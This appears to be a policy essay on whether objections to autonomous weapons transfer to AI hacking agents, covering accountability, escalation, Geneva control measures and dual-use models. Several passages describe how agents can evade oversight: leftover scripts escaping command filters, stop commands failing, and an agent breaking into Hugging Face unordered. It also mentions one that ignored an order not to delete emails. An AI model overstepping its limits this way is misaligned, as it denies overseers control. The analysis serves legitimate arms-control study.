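Commanders are mainly unsure what a drone will hit, but with a cyber agent they may also be unsure how far the effects will spread. An army and a hospital may use the same operating system, so a flaw that lets the agent into one lets it into the other. Military and civilian data also pass through the same cables and data centres. Code that copies itself can reach any connected machine with the right flaw, as NotPetya did.

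The ICRC proposes limiting the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, because the status of other targets can change. A civilian bus may carry soldiers for a while and then go back to carrying civilians before the weapon strikes. The problem is much harder for software because few computers are military by nature. An ordinary server becomes a military objective because of how an army uses it. The ICRC's restriction would therefore rule out most of the targets a cyber agent is likely to meet, probably including the substation.

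However, software can check its surroundings before it acts, as Stuxnet did, and an agent might read a server's files, find that a hospital depends on it and stop. Heyns reported the view that a machine should be judged against the human who would otherwise decide. A human hacker in an unfamiliar network often doesn't know what else a server supports either, so part of the uncertainty comes from cyber operations in general.

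*Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law*, a paper from the Australian Army's research centre, finds that autonomous cyber operations raise the same core legal issues as other cyber operations, but that AI makes unpredictable or unintended effects more likely. The objection about unpredictability is therefore at least as strong for an agent that moves through shared networks as for a drone. It is much weaker for software whose makers have reproduced and tested the single isolated system it acts on.

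### Finding someone responsible

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) argues that punishing people for unlawful acts deters others and gives victims the satisfaction of seeing a guilty party condemned. But nobody can meaningfully punish a robot. Heyns considered who might be held responsible instead, including programmers, manufacturers and commanders, and found difficulties with each. He reasoned that if none of them is suitable, nobody will answer for what the weapon does, and states should treat it as unlawful.

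The legal difficulty is mainly about intent, so it applies equally to software. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that a commander who contributes to an unlawful attack is legally responsible only with intent, knowledge or recklessness. Buchan and Tsagourias apply this to cyber operations in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (2020). A commander who launches a cyber weapon to kill civilians is guilty of a war crime. But they argue that if the weapon makes its own targeting decisions in a changing environment, nobody can say that the commander intended the crime or knew it would happen. They add that the International Criminal Court's rules on intent do not include recklessness, so even a commander who knowingly took the risk might escape conviction there.

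Buchan and Tsagourias suggest treating the weapon as the commander's subordinate because, like a soldier, it makes its own decisions within a system of command. Commanders are already liable if they fail to prevent or punish crimes that they knew or should have known their soldiers were committing. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* objects that this doctrine assumes a relationship between people and requires a subordinate who has committed every element of a crime and whom a court could punish. This seems a serious obstacle because an agent has no guilty mind, so when it kills civilians by mistake, there is no crime for the commander to have prevented.

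A related problem arises for civilians who hack on behalf of a country at war. Under Red Cross guidance from 2009, civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. Their act must normally cause harm in one step or be an integral part of a specific operation that does. Saito and colleagues explain that someone who lays a mine qualifies because that person has already decided what will set it off. The author of a worm has likewise written the rules it follows, but an AI agent makes the important decisions after its user has left.

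Saito and colleagues rank instructions on five levels, from a complete attack plan to a bare objective. "Cut the power to the air base" is close to the last level. They conclude that the guidance, read strictly, puts a civilian who gives such an order in the same category as a worker in a weapons factory, even though the civilian chose the enemy and the aim. An uncomfortable consequence is that a hacker may gain legal protection by giving vaguer orders.

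In *War Torts*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2016) proposes holding states liable instead of looking for a guilty person. She starts from the difference between criminal law, which punishes moral wrongs, and tort law, which makes people pay for harm they have wrongly caused. If a state fields an autonomous weapon that causes a serious violation of IHL, the state would have to compensate the victims, even if nobody had been careless. Many legal systems already impose such strict liability on people who keep dangerous animals. Crootof expects strict liability to discourage states from overusing autonomous weapons and to give them a reason to protect the weapons from hackers. An independent tribunal could hear the claims, and special representatives could sue on behalf of victims who lack the means.

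Crootof thinks states may object less to paying compensation than to being blamed. In 1988, an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner that its combat system had mislabelled as a fighter jet, killing 290 people. The United States settled Iran's claim for $61.8 million in 1996 without ever admitting fault.

The law on attributing acts to states fits this proposal well. Nayak and colleagues point out that whatever a military cyber unit does counts as its state's conduct, whether a person or a program carried out each step. Their model treaty text is weaker than Crootof's proposal because it could leave victims without compensation. A state could avoid liability by showing that it had kept good control of the system and that the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits.

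*International Cybertorts* (Crootof, 2018) proposes extending state liability to cyber operations that cause significant harm across borders, in peace as well as war. The victim's government could then demand compensation instead of retaliating. Crootof would apply strict liability to intentional harm and to extremely hazardous activities, but leaves open the standard for accidents during lawful operations. She also discusses reducing a claim if the victim had neglected its own security. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022) addresses the lack of any liability for wartime harm that is unintended and lawful.

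All this depends on identifying the attacker and getting it to pay. The attacker may be harder to identify when it uses an agent instead of a drone, because there may be no wreckage, only a trail through rented computers in several countries. Even confident identification has achieved little so far. Governments or major security companies had publicly named a state in all eleven operations that Nayak and colleagues studied, but there was almost no compensation or legal consequence. The United States could pay for the airliner without accepting blame because everyone knew whose ship had fired. A government that denies having carried out a cyber operation can't easily do the same.

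The responsibility objection therefore applies fully to cyber operations where individual responsibility is concerned. State liability could in principle close much of the responsibility gap, but secrecy makes it harder to enforce for cyber operations than for drones. Heyns suggested requiring autonomous weapons to record what they do. Software can easily do this, but a covert unit has a strong incentive to delete the records.

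### Speed and escalation

Heyns observed that autonomous systems react far faster than people, and that supervisors may have little real ability to override them. UNIDIR warned that military systems could trigger one another, as trading programs do in a flash crash. Together, these points suggest that autonomous systems could start a war between two states before anyone had decided to fight.

The premise about speed clearly holds for software. But the argument also depends on cyberattacks leading to armed force, and most of the evidence suggests they rarely do. *The Cyber-Escalation Fallacy* (Lonergan 2022) describes the negligible role of cyberattacks in Russia's war in Ukraine as unsurprising. It also counts hundreds of cyber incidents between rival states, none of which escalated to war. North Korea, for example, carried out at least four major cyberattacks on South Korea, including one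 in 2013 that disrupted banks and media companies.

Wargames have produced similar evidence. *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (The Monkey Cage, 2018) describes a game in which military officers and students played China and the United States in a dispute over the South China Sea. The players often tried to calm the crisis and rarely used offensive cyber operations. In *What do we know about cyber escalation?* (2019), Jensen and Valeriano concluded from simulations and surveys that cyber operations give leaders a way to respond without military force.

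The Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation, objected that the studies behind this conclusion were not designed to test whether cyber operations calm a crisis. Jensen, Valeriano and Whitt (2024) have since partly answered this objection. In experimental wargames between equally powerful rivals, they randomly chose which players could respond by cyber means. Players with that option escalated less, because they used it in place of conventional force.

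Wargames cannot fully replace experience of a real crisis, and Fischerkeller (2021) notes in *What Do We Know about Cyber Operations During Crises?* that nobody has seen cyber operations used in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed peers. The historical record may also be reassuring partly because states avoided the most dangerous operations. Successful deterrence leaves no evidence (Booth and Reddie, 2026, *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*). *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) distinguishes ordinary periods, when cyber operations can relieve pressure, from acute crises, when the advantage of surprise tempts leaders to strike early.

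These findings may not carry over well to autonomous operations, because the explanations for restraint depend on how people behave. One article in War on the Rocks attributes restraint to deterrence and tacit bargaining, in which states fear retaliation for deadly operations and gradually learn one another's limits. An agent does not fear retaliation, and it respects those limits only if someone has built them in. In the 2024 experiment, cyber options reduced escalation because players deliberately chose them over something worse. An agent that strikes back automatically has made no such choice, so the other side would be wrong to interpret its response as restraint. Agents can also start an incident without orders, as they did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

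Autonomy could also worsen misunderstandings. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) describes how a state might use force after discovering intruders who could be either spying or preparing an attack. When people run the intrusion, their government knows what they are doing and can try to reassure the other side, but a government that has launched an autonomous agent may not know which networks the agent has entered.

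Still, in most cases people would decide whether to respond with missiles. Even if two sets of agents exchanged attacks within minutes, their governments could take days to respond militarily. South Korea's experience suggests that governments with time to decide may hold back. The danger is greatest if the agents kill many people or disable the systems that warn of an attack, since leaders may think waiting is too risky. The evidence from human-run operations suggests that escalation to war is less likely than the objection assumes, but it is little help in judging how quickly autonomous cyber operations could get out of control.

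Another of Heyns's worries about the use of force hardly applies to cyber operations. He argued that governments will fight more readily if robots take the risks instead of soldiers, but human hackers already work in safety, so replacing them with agents removes no danger that might have held a government back. Agents may still make attacks more frequent, but by lowering their cost rather than the risk to the people who carry them out.

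### Cheap copies

Heyns warned that the first states to field autonomous weapons would not necessarily keep their advantage. Other states would buy or build their own, and some of these weapons might reach armed groups that are less likely to follow rules. The ICRC also fears that criminals and terrorists could use them outside war. If the weapons are cheap and hard to contain, and some who acquire them will ignore the law, a state that develops them also puts people at risk from users it never meant to arm.

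The premise about cost is stronger for software, because a thief can copy a stolen program indefinitely, unlike a stolen drone. Crootof gives the example of Eternal Blue, a hacking tool that the US National Security Agency developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked. In 2017 attackers used it in WannaCry, which crippled 200,000 computers in more than 150 countries, and in NotPetya. Western governments blamed two US rivals, North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya.

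There are also many potential users. Saito and colleagues describe the IT Army of Ukraine, a volunteer hacking force whose Telegram channel gained about 300,000 subscribers within weeks of Russia's 2022 invasion. Its targets included Russian online pharmacies and food delivery services. The volunteers mostly flooded websites with traffic, which does limited damage. They could run AI agents on their own computers with publicly available software, and no company could stop them.

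Unlike a drone, a hacking tool that relies on one flaw stops working on machines whose owners have installed the fix. Such fixes help less against agents that can find new flaws. General-purpose models will also keep spreading for civilian reasons, whatever armies do. The objection that these weapons will spread is therefore a good reason to worry about autonomous hacking, but a weaker reason to expect military restraint alone to contain it.

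| Objection | Does it transfer? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A machine should not decide to kill | Partly | It applies when software selects people, for instance through their medical devices, but most operations target equipment. |
| Nobody can foresee the effects well enough | Fully | Shared software and networks often make the problem worse. |
| Nobody can fairly answer for the harm | Fully | The gap in criminal intent is the same, and secrecy makes state liability harder to enforce. |
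| Machine speed drives escalation | Partly | Agents can act faster than people can intervene, but people would usually still decide whether to use armed force. |
| Force becomes easier when no soldiers are at risk | Not at all | Human hackers already work in safety. |
| Cheap autonomy spreads to many actors | Fully | Copying software costs almost nothing. |

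## What human control would mean in a cyber operation

Two of the objections to autonomous weapons that apply fully to hacking agents are that nobody can foresee the effects and that nobody can fairly be held responsible for them. The usual remedy proposed in Geneva for both is to keep a human in control. That control is at least easy to picture for a drone operator with a video feed and an abort button. When an agent takes hundreds of small steps through networks its commander has never seen, it is much less clear which steps need a human and what that human has to know.

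### Three accounts of control

The account of human control most closely tied to the weapons talks is Heather Roff and Richard Moyes's briefing paper for the CCW's 2016 meeting of experts. They require a person to make a deliberate judgement about each attack, with accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the context. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent, the person must be able to intervene in time, and somebody must be accountable for the result. Nayak and colleagues, who use the literature on control to build a score for cyber weapons, treat judgement over each engagement as this account's decisive test.

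For the substation agent, the outcome of that test depends on what counts as one attack. If cutting the power to the air base is a single attack, the commander who orders it may have made the necessary judgement. If every machine the agent disables is a separate attack, someone has to watch the whole operation. Drones raise the same problem, but a drone strike happens at one place and time, while a single order against a network may disable forty servers in different buildings over a week.

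Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) set two conditions for human control, neither of which requires anyone to be present at the attack. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The second, tracing, requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does.

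Tracking concerns what the system would do if the facts were different. Suppose the commander would call off the operation on learning that the substation also supplies a clinic. The agent tracks that reason only if it would detect the clinic and stop. An officer who approves every step without looking adds nothing to tracking, whereas a well-built agent working alone might satisfy it. Tracing requires one person who understands both the system and the mission. That is harder to satisfy if the agent runs on a general-purpose model, because the knowledge is split between the engineers who trained the model and the officer who knows the mission.

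Merel Ekelhof (2019) starts from how armed forces choose targets in practice. In a planned air strike, a pilot may release a guided bomb on coordinates that others chose, without seeing the target. By then, commanders have set the objective, analysts have vetted the target, planners and lawyers have estimated the harm to civilians, and someone senior has approved the strike. Control is therefore spread across the targeting process, and most of it is exercised by people other than the one who releases the weapon.

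Military cyber operations fit this description quite well, since they also involve long intelligence work and legal advice. But Ekelhof assumes that people carry out the early stages. An agent given only the goal of cutting the power finds the target, chooses the method and acts after the analysts and lawyers have finished their work. To keep control over target selection, people have to choose the target themselves or limit the agent's choices.

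Whether Stuxnet was under human control depends on the account. It fails Roff and Moyes's requirement of timely intervention, because nobody could intervene once the worm was inside Natanz. It does better on Ekelhof's account, because people did the targeting work in advance. The worm also tracked the fact that mattered most to its makers, whether it had found the right equipment, but it could not respond to other morally relevant facts, such as whether a technician was standing next to a centrifuge.

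### The measures in the Geneva text

The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS is more practical than any of these theories, because it lists measures for ensuring human judgement and control. The group wanted the people responsible for a system to be able to anticipate and control its effects, partly by limiting where, for how long and against what it operates. The table gives a plausible cyber counterpart for each measure and shows what happened to the measure in the September 2026 report.

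*‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean news weekly Hankyoreh21, compares the adopted report with the June draft and is the main source on the deletions.

| Measure | Cyber counterpart | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the types of target | List of permitted systems | No deletion reported |
| Limit the duration | Expiry date | No deletion reported |
| Limit the geographical scope | Network boundary | No deletion reported |
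| Limit the number of engagements | Cap on machines affected | Dropped |
| No significant change of mission parameters without a human | Limits on replanning | Dropped |
| Timely deactivation | Stop command | No deletion reported |
| Understanding gained through testing | Trials on a copy of the network | Weakened |

"No deletion reported" is weak evidence that a measure survived. Robert in den Bosch gave it some support when he told the preparatory committee, according to the UN transcript, that the report specifies how people exercise control and includes measures for doing so. The group's 2023 report also called for limits on types of target, duration and geographical scope, so delegations had already accepted those three.

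The two measures that disappeared were among those that Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) had asked delegates just days earlier to keep. Delegations apparently removed or softened the restriction on mission parameters in the last hours, since Türkiye was still putting on record how it understood that draft paragraph on the final afternoon, according to the United Nations transcript.

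Delegates also changed "human judgement and control" in the June draft to "control and human judgement" in the adopted text. 한겨레21 reports that Portugal and Pakistan were among those who wanted to keep the original wording, because the new wording could allow a machine to do the controlling. This is a realistic possibility with software, since engineers routinely use one program to restrict another. A state could now argue that a filter on an agent's commands is the required control.

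### Permitted systems and network boundaries

A list of permitted systems would contain the machines the agent may disable or damage. It can identify them individually, for example by network address or serial number, or by description, as Stuxnet's makers did. The agent would need a second list of machines it may enter but not harm, since it has to pass through the maintenance company's network to reach the substation. The Geneva measures include no such list because they cover only the targets a system engages.

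Naming the target machines works if planners already know the network. But addresses change when the owner reorganises it, and in a commercial data centre one address may serve hundreds of customers. If planners know only that the substation must have a control system, they have to describe it, and the agent then decides what matches. A strict list could also take the agent outside the rules on human control, because an agent whose specific targets were named by people may no longer meet the characterisation of a LAWS.

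Geographical limits work poorly in cyber operations. A ministry may keep its files in a data centre in a neutral country, so a limit drawn on a map could exclude the target and include the hospital across the street from the ministry. A boundary around part of a network is more useful. For example, the substation agent might have permission to act only inside the power company's control network and one named account at the maintenance company.

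Such boundaries fail when the planners' picture of the network is out of date. Companies merge, share systems with suppliers and forget about old connections. NotPetya spread from Ukrainian offices to the rest of the world through ordinary connections like these. Effects can also cross a boundary that the agent respects. For example, opening breakers inside the boundary can cut power to a clinic outside it.

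The weakest way for operators to enforce these limits is to write them into the agent's instructions. The agent can lose track of them, as happened to the user whose agent lost track of an order not to delete emails. A separate program that checks each command against the list is better because it still works if the agent forgets the limits. However, it can check only the commands that go through it. If the agent leaves a script on a laptop at the maintenance company, the script can contact other machines without being checked. And if the whole agent runs inside the enemy's network, the checking program has to run there too, where the defenders or the agent might alter it.

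### Expiry dates and caps

Stuxnet was built to stop spreading after a set date in June 2012, and the copies on USB sticks deleted themselves after infecting three computers. It still spread far beyond Natanz, because the three-computer limit applied to each copy rather than to the total number of infections, and because the worm also spread over local networks.

An agent that is cut off from its operators has to check its expiry date against the clock of the machine it is on. That clock may be wrong, or a defender may have changed it. Expiry also stops the agent without undoing what it did. For example, a hidden account that it created for later use remains, and any criminal who finds the account could use it.

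A time limit restricts a software agent much less than it restricts a drone. A drone that searches for an hour can attack a few targets before it runs out of ammunition or fuel. An agent that sends three requests a second can send more than 10,000 in the same time. The cap on engagements, which the GGE dropped, would therefore have been a more useful model for cyber operations.

A cap on the number of machines may not limit the damage, because one physical server can run hundreds of virtual machines and one update server can send a program to every computer in a company. An agent allowed to affect only one machine could cause damage like NotPetya's if it chose an update server. A better cap would count the systems or people that depend on a machine, but planners often don't have this information, so the agent would have to estimate it.

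Operators who use several agents at once also need a shared count of the machines affected. OpenAI's browser test involved up to 64 sub-agents, and if each had its own cap of ten machines, they could affect 640 in total. A central counter prevents this as long as every agent can reach it. Otherwise, the operators can divide the cap among the agents in advance, so that an agent that loses its connection can use only its own share.

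### Changes of plan

Operators use an agent mainly because it can keep changing its plan as it works. If a person had to approve every change, the operator might as well use ordinary tools. A workable rule would let only a person change the order's goal, permitted systems, permitted effects and expiry date, while the agent could choose its own tools and route within those limits.

Some changes of route matter as much as a change of goal. An agent that switches to a supply-chain attack still has the substation as its goal, but it now endangers the supplier's other customers. The September draft by In den Bosch used "material" for changes that need a human, because he found terms such as "substantially" ambiguous, according to the UN transcript. It is still unclear whether the switch to the supplier would count as material and so need approval. An order to the agent could settle this by forbidding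 attacks through suppliers or by requiring a person to approve each one.

The December draft gives real-time machine learning as an example of how a system might change its own parameters. Today's agents usually go wrong in a different way. A language model normally doesn't retrain itself during an operation, but as its record of instructions and results grows, it may overlook an early instruction or interpret it differently. The measure's general wording could cover this, but someone who looked only for retraining would miss it.

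A lost connection makes replanning harder to control because the agent cannot request approval. It can keep to its old limits or stop, but the operator's silence must never count as permission to exceed them. This rule is easy to write but hard to apply when the network differs from what planners expected and the agent can do nothing useful within those limits, because that is when interpreting them loosely would most help it reach its goal.

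### Stopping an agent

An agent is easier to stop than a drone in one respect. Most agents depend on a large model in a data centre, so an agent can't choose any further steps if its operators cut off its access to the model or the connection fails. But scripts and scheduled tasks that it has already started will continue. To attack an isolated network like the one at Natanz, the operators would have to send the model in with the agent, and then no stop command could reach it.

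One solution is an agent that stops unless it regularly receives permission to continue. Military users may dislike this because a defender could end the attack by unplugging a cable, and the regular messages would make the agent easier to find. The December draft also accepts weapons that deactivate themselves. A timer inside the agent could do this without messages, but it couldn't respond to anything that happens before the time is up.

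The WannaCry worm of 2017 had an accidental stop command. Before doing damage, it tried to connect to an unregistered web address, and it shut down if the connection succeeded. A security researcher registered the address, which stopped most of the attack, but the worm kept running on machines that could not reach the address. A deliberate stop command should work without an outside connection, and only the operator should be able to trigger it.

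Stopping an agent at the wrong moment can also do harm. If it is halfway through rewriting a controller's settings, the equipment may end up in a worse state than if the agent had finished. The European Union's AI Act, as quoted by Nayak and colleagues, requires that people be able to stop a high-risk system "in a safe state". For the substation agent, this could mean keeping a record of every change so that someone can reverse it, though stopping the agent would not in itself restore power to the clinic.

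### Understanding through testing

The December draft calls for realistic simulations so that commanders and operators understand what a system can do. According to the ICRC, the July version went further and required tests in realistic and variable environments. For an agent, the obvious method is to build a copy of the target network and run the operation on it many times.

Planners can do this well only for a network they already know. For the maintenance company, they could build several plausible versions of its network and see how the agent behaves in each, but the real network will contain something they left out. Results also vary between attempts on the same network. The agent that completed AISI's industrial range failed in most of its attempts, so one successful rehearsal proves little. Tests also go out of date when a company replaces the model behind the agent. The June draft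 required a new review after changes that affect targeting, but 한겨레21 lists this requirement among the deletions.

Delegates argued in September about how much understanding a state could reasonably demand. Russia, India and Israel said it was unclear what terms such as explainability and traceability meant. A representative of the University of Nottingham then offered definitions, describing predictability as the ability to reliably anticipate a system's behaviour under foreseeable conditions of use. Türkiye objected that absolute predictability was unrealistic for systems that learn, and Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for it.

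Pakistan seems right about weapons in general, but even the modest definition is demanding for an agent in an unfamiliar network, where conditions are hard to foresee. The final text contains none of these terms and requires only that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of a system. In den Bosch had explained on 3 September that actual understanding is difficult to ensure. Tracing, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe it, needs a person who does understand the system, so a manual that nobody on duty has read might satisfy the Geneva text without meeting their requirement.

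Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) told delegates that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control. The campaign therefore welcomed the draft's further measures on responsibility, including clear interfaces and training.

The most important deletion from the draft for cyber operations may be a rule outside the list of control measures. Until September, the draft prohibited the use of a LAWS if nobody could anticipate and limit its effects as IHL requires. Israel argued that IHL requires a reasonable assessment of the expected harm, based on the information available, but does not require people to foresee the effects of the weapon itself. The United States considered the rule redundant because another paragraph already required lawful use. Austria could not understand the objections, since the rule had long been in the text and no delegation had questioned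 it. The underlying law on indiscriminate attacks still applies, but the Geneva text no longer specifies what that law means for a system whose users cannot predict where it will go.

### An illustrative operation

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent scans a network of 5,000 machines, 40 of which belong to an air-defence system and are valid targets. The agent finds all 40, but it also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 4,960, or about 50 machines. More than half of the roughly 90 machines it selects are therefore mistakes.

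This agent classifies 99 percent of machines correctly, but that figure is misleading because so few of the machines are targets. Even a small error rate across thousands of other machines produces more wrong selections than there are targets to find.

A cap of 10 reduces the damage but does not improve the selection. If the agent attacks ten of the 90 at random, it will on average hit four or five valid targets and five or six wrong machines. The chance that all ten are valid is about 1 in 6,700. The agent could do better by attacking the machines it is most confident about first, if its confidence is a good guide. In either case, at least 30 of the air-defence machines keep working, which may make the attack pointless.

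If an officer has to approve each selection and takes three minutes over it, reviewing all 90 takes four and a half hours. An officer who makes no mistakes rejects all 50 wrong selections, while one who catches nine out of ten lets about five through. Combining approval with the cap is quicker. An officer who reviews the list in random order and stops after approving ten valid targets will need about 22 reviews, or a little over an hour.

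A network boundary may do more than either. If planners know that all 40 targets are in one section of 500 machines, and keep the agent inside it, the agent could wrongly flag only the other 460. At the same error rate, it would flag about five of them.

| Arrangement | Valid targets hit | Wrong machines hit | Approval time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 40 | About 50 | None |
| Cap of 10, chosen at random | 4 or 5 | 5 or 6 | None |
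| Approval by an officer who makes no mistakes | 40 | 0 | 4½ hours |
| Boundary around 500 machines | 40 | About 5 | None |
| Boundary and approval | 40 | 0 | 2¼ hours |

Real errors would be less evenly spread. An agent that confuses one kind of server with an air-defence computer is likely to do so every time, and if a hospital uses that kind of server, most of the mistakes could be there. An officer might notice such a pattern more easily than scattered errors.

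The example also assumes the error rate is known. Suppose testers try the agent on 300 machines that are not targets and it flags none of them. If errors are independent, the testers can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 1 percent, the rate that led to 50 mistakes here. To show with the same confidence that the agent would make no more than about five mistakes on the full network, they would need to test it on about 3,000 machines without an error.

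### Approval or limits set beforehand

Four and a half hours is a long time if enemy missiles are already in the air, and the defenders may discover the agent while it waits. Critics can reasonably say that an approval rule removes the speed the military wanted from the agent. The objection is weaker for an operation that took months to prepare. The agent could scan the network quickly and then wait while an officer reviews its selections, as long as it can keep its access.

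Approval may also become a formality. The December draft asks states to mitigate automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestions too readily. An officer reviewing the sixtieth selection of the afternoon may well have stopped looking closely. Three minutes per review is within the two to ten that operators in the 2025 espionage campaign spent, but an officer who relies entirely on the agent's own report can catch only the mistakes visible in it.

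The example suggests that this danger grows as the agent improves. When more than half of the selections are wrong, the officer will keep finding errors and has reason to stay alert. With the boundary in place, about eight in nine are right, and approving everything starts to look sensible. The officer's approval is therefore least reliable when few mistakes remain, though one of them could be the hospital.

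Supporters of autonomy reply that people can exercise control by setting limits beforehand. According to 한겨레21, Pakistan distinguished human judgement from human control in 2025. Judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive and whether the attackers have taken feasible precautions, while control means being able to put those decisions into effect, for instance by starting or stopping an attack, or by fixing the area, duration and type of target in advance. Türkiye stated that control does not require constant direct supervision, and that a system may act on its own within parameters a human has already authorised. Russia also calls human control important but wants each state to choose what form it takes.

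The reply is convincing up to a point. The boundary in the example prevented about 45 of the 50 mistakes without taking any of the officer's time during the operation. Ekelhof's account also supports the reply, since people do much of their targeting work before a mission. But Article 36's old complaint still applies, because a human always sets some parameters. "Cut the power by Friday, using any network you can reach" sets a goal and a deadline, but hardly anyone would call it control. A limit should count as control only if the person setting it could use it to work out who might get hurt. Limiting the agent to a section of 500 known machines passes that test, but limiting it to "the enemy's networks" does not. Preset limits are therefore most convincing for networks that planners have already mapped, where they have less need for an agent that can find its own way.

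Good limits also cannot fully replace the ability to stop an operation. Nayak and colleagues score a system from 0 to 1 on how well the state understands it (25 percent of the score), can predict it (25 percent), can override it (30 percent) and can audit it afterwards (10 percent), and on whether the state has time to intervene (10 percent). They give Stuxnet 0.44 and Volt Typhoon, the long intrusion into American infrastructure, 0.66. The pass mark is 0.875 for a target with an 85 percent chance of being civilian and 0.98 for a wholly civilian one.

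These weights and scores are illustrative. A system with perfect marks for everything except override, where it gets only 0.60, would pass with an overall score of 0.88, although the model requires about 0.93 for override. Nayak and colleagues recognise this problem and require a separate check on each component. A state should do the same with the Geneva measures, because a carefully prepared list of targets doesn't help if it turns out to be wrong and nobody can recall the agent.

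For the substation, the commander could combine several of these controls. The agent would be allowed to move through the maintenance company's network and open one set of breakers, but not to attack through other suppliers, and it would have a deadline. It would also have to wait for an officer's approval before opening the breakers. Approval might take a few minutes, during which an officer with information from outside the network could check whether the line also supplies a clinic.

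## General-purpose AI models and the idea of a weapon

A treaty that required a deadline and an approval step for the substation agent would first have to define which software it covers. A blinding laser can be identified by its design, but a hacking agent is harder to define because the AI model inside it may be the same one that a software company uses to repair its products.

Some people conclude that rules about types of weapon cannot work for general-purpose AI models, which are built for many uses, because such rules need a distinct object that lawyers and soldiers can recognise. A general-purpose model uses the same skills to find software flaws whether its user wants to fix them or exploit them. Banning the model would therefore also stop the repairs, and an exemption for repairs would let everyone keep the model.

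The premise about skills is well supported. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced early access to Claude Mythos Preview for organisations that maintain critical software, attributes the model's hacking ability to its general strength in programming and reasoning. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system often used for firewalls, that let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. It also found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The maintainers fixed both flaws after Anthropic reported them, but an attacker would have had to do the same work to find them.

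Even the later steps may differ only in what the company allows. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how GPT-5.5 handled one publicly known flaw at different levels of access. With standard access, it refused to write a working attack. For vetted defenders, it wrote the attack and a test server, but would not run the attack against a live machine. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, wrote a program for attacking the live machine and tried it on the test server. OpenAI had trained that version mainly to refuse less, and did not intend it to be much more capable. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes an even closer case from late 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and only vetted organisations can use it.

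So there is no separate attack model to ban. But the argument also depends on the model being the weapon, and an agent consists of more than a model.

### The parts of a hacking agent

To attack the substation, someone has to combine a model with tools, instructions and access.

The model by itself is a large file of numbers that a program uses to turn one text into another, and the model can't connect to another machine. If hacking skill were enough to make a model a weapon, nearly every strong programming model would be one.

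The model acts through tools such as network scanners and password-guessing programs, which administrators also use to check their own systems. Some attack code is more specialised, like the part of Stuxnet that changed the speed of the centrifuges. Such code is the easiest component to call a weapon because it has little plausible civilian use. The substation agent does not need such code because it opens the breakers with the engineers' own command.

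A general-purpose agent's purpose comes from its instructions. An electricity company could ask an agent to look for weaknesses in its own substation, and the same work becomes part of an attack if the agent is ordered to cut the power to an air base. But an officer can write that order in seconds and delete it afterwards, and a state at peace could go years without having one on file.

Access means something such as a stolen password or a hidden account at a maintenance company. It distinguishes an attacker from a security tester better than their tools do, because the tester has the owner's permission. However, spies need the same access, and few people would call a stolen password a weapon.

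A model combined with a target, access and permission to act is a better candidate for a weapon than any of those parts alone. International humanitarian law already distinguishes between making a weapon and using it. Saito and colleagues explain that, under the Red Cross guidance of 2009, a civilian who assembles the components of a homemade bomb takes no direct part in hostilities, but one who plants the bomb does. By analogy, the engineers who train a model build a state's capacity, while the officer who gives an agent a target, access and permission to act is preparing an attack. The analogy is imperfect because a bomb is a weapon before anyone plants it, whereas an agent may become one only when it receives its orders.

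Nayak and colleagues' proposed definition of an autonomous cyber weapon also depends on how a system is deployed, because it excludes systems whose every action a human approves. An officer could therefore turn an agent into a weapon, or back into an ordinary tool, by changing its approval setting.

### When a tool needs a legal review

Armies face a similar question when they review new weapons. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) concludes that software made for civilian purposes should undergo a review when a state acquires it for use in conflict. Cyber weapons that can inflict harm and destruction need a review, but tools that a state intends to use only below the threshold of armed conflict do not. American policy similarly requires a review when the Defense Department acquires a cyber weapon but does not treat every cyber capability as a weapon, according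 to the Lieber Institute's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict*.

A general-purpose model is therefore not exempt from review just because a company made it for programmers. But acquisition is an awkward time to review one, because nobody has yet chosen the tools, the target or the limits. The complete substation agent might exist for only a few hours before the attack, so the German practice of reviewing cyber means during operational planning suits an agent better.

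States also need to decide when a changed agent requires a new review. A common standard requires one only for significant changes. If every new target and set of permissions counts as significant, lawyers will have to review almost every operation. If none does, they will review the model once and never examine the agent that carries out the attack. States have little practice to draw on because, according to Nayak and colleagues, no state has publicly reviewed an AI cyber weapon.

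### Defining a weapon by its purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with the same kind of dual use. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, and armies used it as a poison gas in the First World War. Article II of the treaty defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its effect on life processes. Such a chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, law enforcement, and military uses that do not rely on toxicity as a method of warfare.

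A treaty could ban cyber weapons even though the same AI models have legitimate uses. It could define a cyber weapon as an AI agent that its holder intends to use to disable or destroy other people's systems, and permit research, defence and authorised testing.

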